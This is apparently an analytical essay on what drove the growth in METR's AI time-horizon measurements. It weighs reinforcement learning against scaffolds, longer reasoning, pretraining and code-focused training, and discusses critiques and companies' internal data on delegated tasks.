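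The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones steepened the trend, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. That difference cannot have created the acceleration, because growth since 2024 was also much faster than the long-run average on the original tasks.

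A more basic objection is that the method itself produces the smooth trend. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that assuming a logistic curve almost guarantees that a model that solves one more task will continue the trend, especially as METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. But METR fits the curves without using release dates, so the method doesn't favor any particular growth rate. Even if the objection were right, it would explain a steady trend better than one that got steeper.

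The data are less helpful for determining the trend's shape. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 results. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their predictions were very different. Epoch AI similarly found that several accelerating curves fit nearly as well as a clean break.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

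METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They let difficulty rise with the time a human needs at whatever rate best fit the data, as long as it never fell. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

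The best models crossed this range at about the time reasoning models appeared. GPT-4o was near the bottom of it in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well beyond it nine months later. A model that can do 2-minute tasks half the time needs only slightly more ability to do 30-minute tasks half the time. Steady progress could therefore have looked like a sudden leap caused by reasoning models.

However, the flat stretch probably explains little of the change in METR's published trend. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score, which doesn't have to be converted into human time. On a logarithmic scale, METR's horizons match a straight-line rescaling of those scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. A straight-line rescaling can't turn steady progress into accelerating progress, so if METR's trend gets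 steeper, the ability scores must be rising faster too.

The match arises because METR's curve does not include the flat stretch. On that curve, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so a small gain in ability does not move a model's horizon across the whole range. METR's horizons therefore measure ability fairly well, but in misleading units. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. This is the least trustworthy part of the scale, and it is the basis for any claim that reasoning models can do tasks ten times longer than GPT-4o could.

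As a second check, growth can be compared below and above the flat stretch. METR estimates that GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was between half a second and three seconds. Growth from there to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes implies a doubling every 5.6 to 8 months. Above the flat stretch, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the doubling times in the table are between 3.2 and 4.7 months. The earlier rate is approximate because GPT-4 is just inside the flat stretch. The flat stretch affects the later rate much less. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's success curves nearly coincide with logistic curves that ignore the flat stretch and share the same β. Horizons also kept growing fast long after the best models had left the flat stretch, where growth is easy.

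The scale may not stay even for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same beyond the current range. Another flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with human time, at say 20 to 100 hours would make horizons rise sharply without much new ability, and a steep stretch would make them stall. The same caution applies to METR's figure of 27 hours, because it comes from new tasks.

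### Horizons at 80% reliability

METR's standard estimates suggest that the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, the opposite of what one might expect if RL mainly made models more reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

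Most of this decline is probably due to the curve METR fits to the results. Strong models occasionally fail very short tasks, which METR's formula treats as extremely unlikely for a model with a long horizon. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve less steep, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours, which is again almost a quarter of the 50% horizon.

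METR's method can't show whether models' 80% time horizons grew faster or slower than their 50% horizons. Each model's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a change at one end moves the other. In METR's tests, curves with the same slope (β) for every model best predicted unseen results, but a shared slope fixes the ratio between the two horizons, so these curves can't show a difference in growth either.

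Methods that don't assume a logistic curve are better suited to this question. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* assumes only that success never rises with task length. For 18 frontier models, the 80% horizon doubled about every 111 to 121 days. This is close to the recent rates for the 50% horizon, and METR also finds the two trends very similar. But the level of the 80% horizon is disputed. Moss argues that METR's 80% figures are wrong by an order of magnitude, while METR's own alternatives change them by at most a factor of two.

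### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the method outside software and found similar exponential trends from different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. In one test of physical work, making coffee, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes.

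The method also works only where the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for a model, and often that time doesn't. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to model success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

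The critic Nathan Witkin, in a comment at Transformer, argues that similar trends in other domains do little to confirm METR's, because many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed task lengths and unrealistic tasks, and developers train heavily on the same kinds of problems. This seems right, because errors that the benchmarks share can produce similar trends. But guessed lengths are a poor explanation for faster growth in mathematics, since Epoch AI's mathematics index does not use human times. Training aimed at the benchmarks could explain it much better, and would affect both software and mathematics.

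## What the growth in task horizons can be credited to

Even if horizons did start growing faster when reasoning models arrived, RL was only one of several things that changed. From 2024 on, developers also let models reason for longer before answering, built better scaffolds, trained better base models and concentrated on code. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) credits the growth to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability. These are abilities that improved, and any of the changes, including RL, could have improved them.

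If RL is the main cause of the growth in task horizons, a pretrained model should have a much longer horizon after RL than before, and more RL should bring more growth. METR mostly tests finished models, so its data can't test the first prediction. The second looks doubtful at least for 2025, when Greenblatt saw large increases in RL but no very large jumps in horizons. The case for RL therefore depends a lot on how much of the growth the other changes can explain.

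### Better scaffolds

If better scaffolds had caused the growth, most of it should disappear when old and new models run in the same scaffold, and a given model should do better in a newer scaffold. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress around the release of Opus 4.5 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It says METR's chart misses this progress because METR runs every model in an in-house scaffold, which is "almost certainly worse".

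In a February note, METR (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in its default scaffolds, and neither product gave a longer horizon. Earlier tests with a few other models had given similar results. This is a bit surprising, given how much work has gone into the products. One possible reason is that many of their features help a person follow and redirect the agent, but none of METR's tasks involve interacting with a person.

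Scaffolds are therefore a poor explanation for METR's trend, though this evidence comes from only two models. They may still explain some of what users noticed in late 2025. They matter more for weak models. Changing the format, for example, raised one base model's score on software repair from 4% to 33%.

### Longer reasoning, or longer tasks

If longer reasoning explains the growth in task horizons, newer models should do little better than older ones when both use the same amount of compute on a task. In a series of posts, Ord (2025) tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from other gains by plotting benchmark scores against the amount of reasoning. Ord split the total gain into two parts. The first is the step from the model before RL up to the reasoning model's trend line, and the second is the further rise along that line as the reasoning gets longer. The second part made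 up 82%, 63% and 92% of the gain on three benchmarks.

But a split like this depends on which change you count first. Suppose a model scores 20% before RL, and 22% if it is made to write ten times as much. After RL, it scores 30% with short reasoning and 80% with long reasoning. Counting RL first gives RL 10 points and longer reasoning 50, which is 83% of the gain. Counting longer reasoning first gives it 2 points and RL 58. Ord's posts describe the longer reasoning as something that RL made possible, so the share credited to longer reasoning isn't really separate from RL's contribution. Epoch AI similarly says that RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of run-time compute, largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs.

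Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, makes a different objection, that longer tasks take more work. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $3. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $24, it uses eight times as much compute but still costs 3% as much as the person. Greenblatt would not call that inference scaling. If the successor instead costs $400, half as much as the person, developers could not repeat that kind of gain many times before the model became too expensive to use. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

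Ord replied with METR's data on cost. He had expected a model with more RL, such as o3, to achieve a longer horizon than o1 at every budget, but the curves of horizon against cost cross for most of OpenAI's models, so the older model does better at some budgets. Greenblatt answered that METR had made these curves by cutting off runs at each budget, without telling the agents to economize. An agent that finishes most of the work near the end of its budget, as GPT-5 tends to, will look bad at low budgets even if it could have worked more cheaply. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best each model could do at each budget, and no one has curves that do. The most direct evidence against an RL gain at a fixed budget is therefore weak.

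A later LessWrong analysis of METR's data estimated that successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a human would, with no upward trend across models. Horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis counted any run costing more than 1/32 of the human price as a failure. Ord had found rising hourly costs by a different method, dividing the budget a model needs to reach a given horizon by that horizon. That budget has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon. For example, GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

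The LessWrong analysis seems the better guide to whether the growth is affordable, but it measures money rather than the amount of reasoning.

Longer reasoning can't fully explain GPT-5.2's progress over o4-mini. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, while GPT-5.2 reached the same score that December with about 5 million.

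### Horizons without written reasoning

If better base models were responsible for the growth in task horizons, models should also have improved quickly at answering without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested this with 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use. Prompts and output restrictions kept the models from writing out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answered.

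They estimated the difficulty of each question in two ways. One was the time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper, taken from existing data, small trials or estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The other was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. They then fitted the same kind of curve as METR.

| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | Doubling time | 95% interval |
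|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | about 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

Extending the first trend backwards from GPT-5.5's three minutes gives a horizon of about 1.4 seconds for GPT-2, which is within METR's range of half a second to three seconds, so the two series start at about the same place. By November 2026, METR's longest horizon was 27 hours, about 540 times GPT-5.5's three minutes. The exact ratio means little because the tasks are different, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of tasks. Ward and colleagues say the trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

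The interval for human time includes METR's long-run doubling time of about six months but not the recent one of under four months. So there is good evidence that horizons without written reasoning have grown more slowly than METR's recent trend, but it is much less clear that they have grown more slowly than its long-run trend.

Dividing the growth into the slow trend and the rest doesn't separate pretraining's contribution from RL's, because GPT-5.5 and the other recent models had RL too. RL changes the same weights that produce an immediate answer, so it may have contributed to the three minutes. Epoch AI doubts that it contributed much, and suggests that this kind of progress may depend on larger models. The slow trend may also understate pretraining's contribution, since reasoning models rarely have to answer at once and may do worse than they could with practice.

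A bigger problem is that better pretraining should also improve written reasoning. A small gain in accuracy per step hardly changes a model's immediate answers, but it compounds over a long task. Pretraining could therefore account for a large part of the 27 hours even though growth without written reasoning is slow. Ward and colleagues do show that the growth depends on models writing out their reasoning and acting on it, which is the behavior that RL trains most directly.

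Some evidence also suggests that a new generation of base models can produce a jump in capability. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's scores on a general capability index. The scores fit fairly well with a jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos family, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A larger model usually means more pretraining, but Anthropic presumably changed its RL at the same time, and dprkay had to guess which family each unnamed model in the graph belonged to.

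### The focus on code

Developers have put much of their effort into programming, so horizons should grow faster on tasks like METR's than elsewhere. The lack of any speed-up on WeirdML and the short horizons for visual computer use are both consistent with this. *How to game the METR plot* adds that most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, a collection with a published description of each task. Some lengths had very few tasks. The range between two and four hours had only six, most of them cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. A developer could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon considerably by training on such contests.

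That shows the measure was vulnerable, not that anyone exploited it. Even on METR's private tasks alone, growth was faster than the long-run trend.

Scaffolds compete with RL as an explanation, but a focus on code doesn't, because RL is one of the ways developers pursue it. They build coding environments for RL, collect agent trajectories for SFT and add repositories to mid-training. The focus explains why progress was fastest in code, but it doesn't show which kind of training produced that progress.

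### A forecast that growth would slow

A LessWrong post from early 2026 estimated that task horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months. It predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months by the end of that year or in 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing budgets. This prediction depends on RL being the cause of the recent growth.

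If RL is 1% of a training budget, a developer can do ten times as much RL by increasing the total budget by 9%. Once RL is half of the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the whole run five and a half times as expensive. On this view, the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from a cheap expansion of RL that developers could make only once.

By November 2026, the slowdown had not clearly arrived. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, almost exactly the rate that the post expected to end, though a trend fitted to several years of models would take a while to show a slowdown. A cruder comparison, starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025, is less decisive. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 16 hours after a year, and doubling every 3.6 months to about 50. METR reported 27 hours, which is between the two, but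 that figure comes from harder tasks, which may have lowered it.

A slowdown on schedule would have been fairly good evidence that RL caused the earlier speed-up. The lack of a clear slowdown is weaker evidence that it didn't, because developers don't publish what share of compute goes to RL, and the condition for the slowdown may not have been met. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, which would let it produce gains for longer.

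AI systems may also have started to speed up the research itself, which the post had named as a reason it could be wrong. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this. The evidence is hard to assess from outside, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Faster research would also improve pretraining, RL and scaffolds together, so if it kept horizons growing, we still couldn't tell from that growth which of the three matters most.

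### Tasks that need judgment

RL works best where a program can check the result, so if RL caused the growth, progress should be slower on work that is hard to check. METR's November 2026 update included hard-to-check tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

The models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Presumably a model can clear the bar without producing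 designs that METR would use.

These results are stronger evidence that skill is lower than that it is growing more slowly. We can't calculate a doubling time from a move from clearly below a bar to just above it, and two kinds of task are too few to establish a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to identify.

Even within software, agents seem to have much longer horizons on tasks that are precisely specified. In March 2026, when METR estimated the best model's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on a few extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. A compiler has a published standard and large collections of tests, so an agent can keep checking its own work for weeks.

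### Delegated work at OpenAI

Companies' internal data cover the messier tasks that benchmarks tend to leave out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents succeeded without help on 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

On METR's curve, the horizon grows with the odds of success. In the OpenAI figures, those odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.9. If the curve's slope (β) were 1, the horizon would have grown by the same factor over seven or eight months, doubling about every five months. METR finds flatter curves for recent models, which would imply faster growth. Taken at face value, then, the OpenAI figures suggest growth fairly close to METR's.

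Agents' average success rates on delegated tasks are hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate and success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but about 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two, the average would be about 52%. If they then learned to delegate three checks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% with no change in the agents.

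The mix of tasks changed during the year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, says that researchers increasingly used agents to monitor runs and provide technical help. They also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of how each task turned out, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The human working times are also estimates. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, but an intervention doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed, since a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have recovered by itself.

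METR had a similar selection problem in a randomized trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help with them, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. OpenAI researchers would bias the result the other way if they gave agents the tasks they expected to go well.

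### Naam's critique and the replies

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that data of this kind discredit the benchmark trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Naam uses scores on Epoch AI's general index to estimate what METR's method would give for the models that OpenAI and Google use. The estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times Google's. A projection for the best models in September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

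Critics replied that the index may not be suitable for this conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies with published data, and that some delegated tasks may be impossible. The first objection is somewhat plausible, because METR's highest reported horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, so a projection of nearly 27 hours at 80% success in September is well above anything METR measured. An Anthropic lead could help explain the factor of 133, but not the factor of 33, because the latter compares estimates for the same models.

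The reply about impossible tasks is stronger than it sounds, because the 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests fail whatever their length, because they are impossible or too vague, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to a quarter of what it was. If 19% fail, the 80% horizon falls to a twentieth of what it was, while the 50% horizon falls by less than 40%.

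OpenAI's numbers look rather like this. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about ten times OpenAI's figure, rather than 33 or 133 times. That comparison mixes different models, and a tenfold gap is still large. Naam seems right that we can't use METR's chart to tell how long a piece of ordinary work an agent can do, but seems to have a much weaker case for treating the whole gap as an error in the chart.

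METR's tasks are self-contained, while a real request from a researcher often relies on unwritten knowledge that colleagues share. An agent without that knowledge may fail a 20-minute task for the same reason it would fail a three-hour one.

### What the lead in checkable work implies

These results suggest that RL is one cause of the growth in task horizons. Horizons are longest on work that a program can check, and their acceleration is clearest in software and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply. If better pretraining were the only cause, horizons on judgment tasks and unusual programming problems would probably have grown at closer to the same pace. Longer reasoning wouldn't obviously help more with checkable work either, unless RL has taught models how to use it there.

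Some of the pattern may have other causes. Developers also use automatic checks to choose trajectories for SFT. *daVinci-Dev*, for example, kept only the runs that passed every test. Checkable tasks also tend to be well specified, which would make them easier for any model, however it was trained. Checkability is evidently not enough for good performance, since OpenAI's agents did badly on complex coding, much of which a program can presumably check.

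Even if RL caused most of the growth, it could have taught the models new skills or elicited skills they already had. Both require a way to tell success from failure, so in either case performance would probably improve much less on tasks that no program can score. METR's chart would also look the same, because it shows how often the finished model succeeds, not how often the same model would have succeeded before RL.
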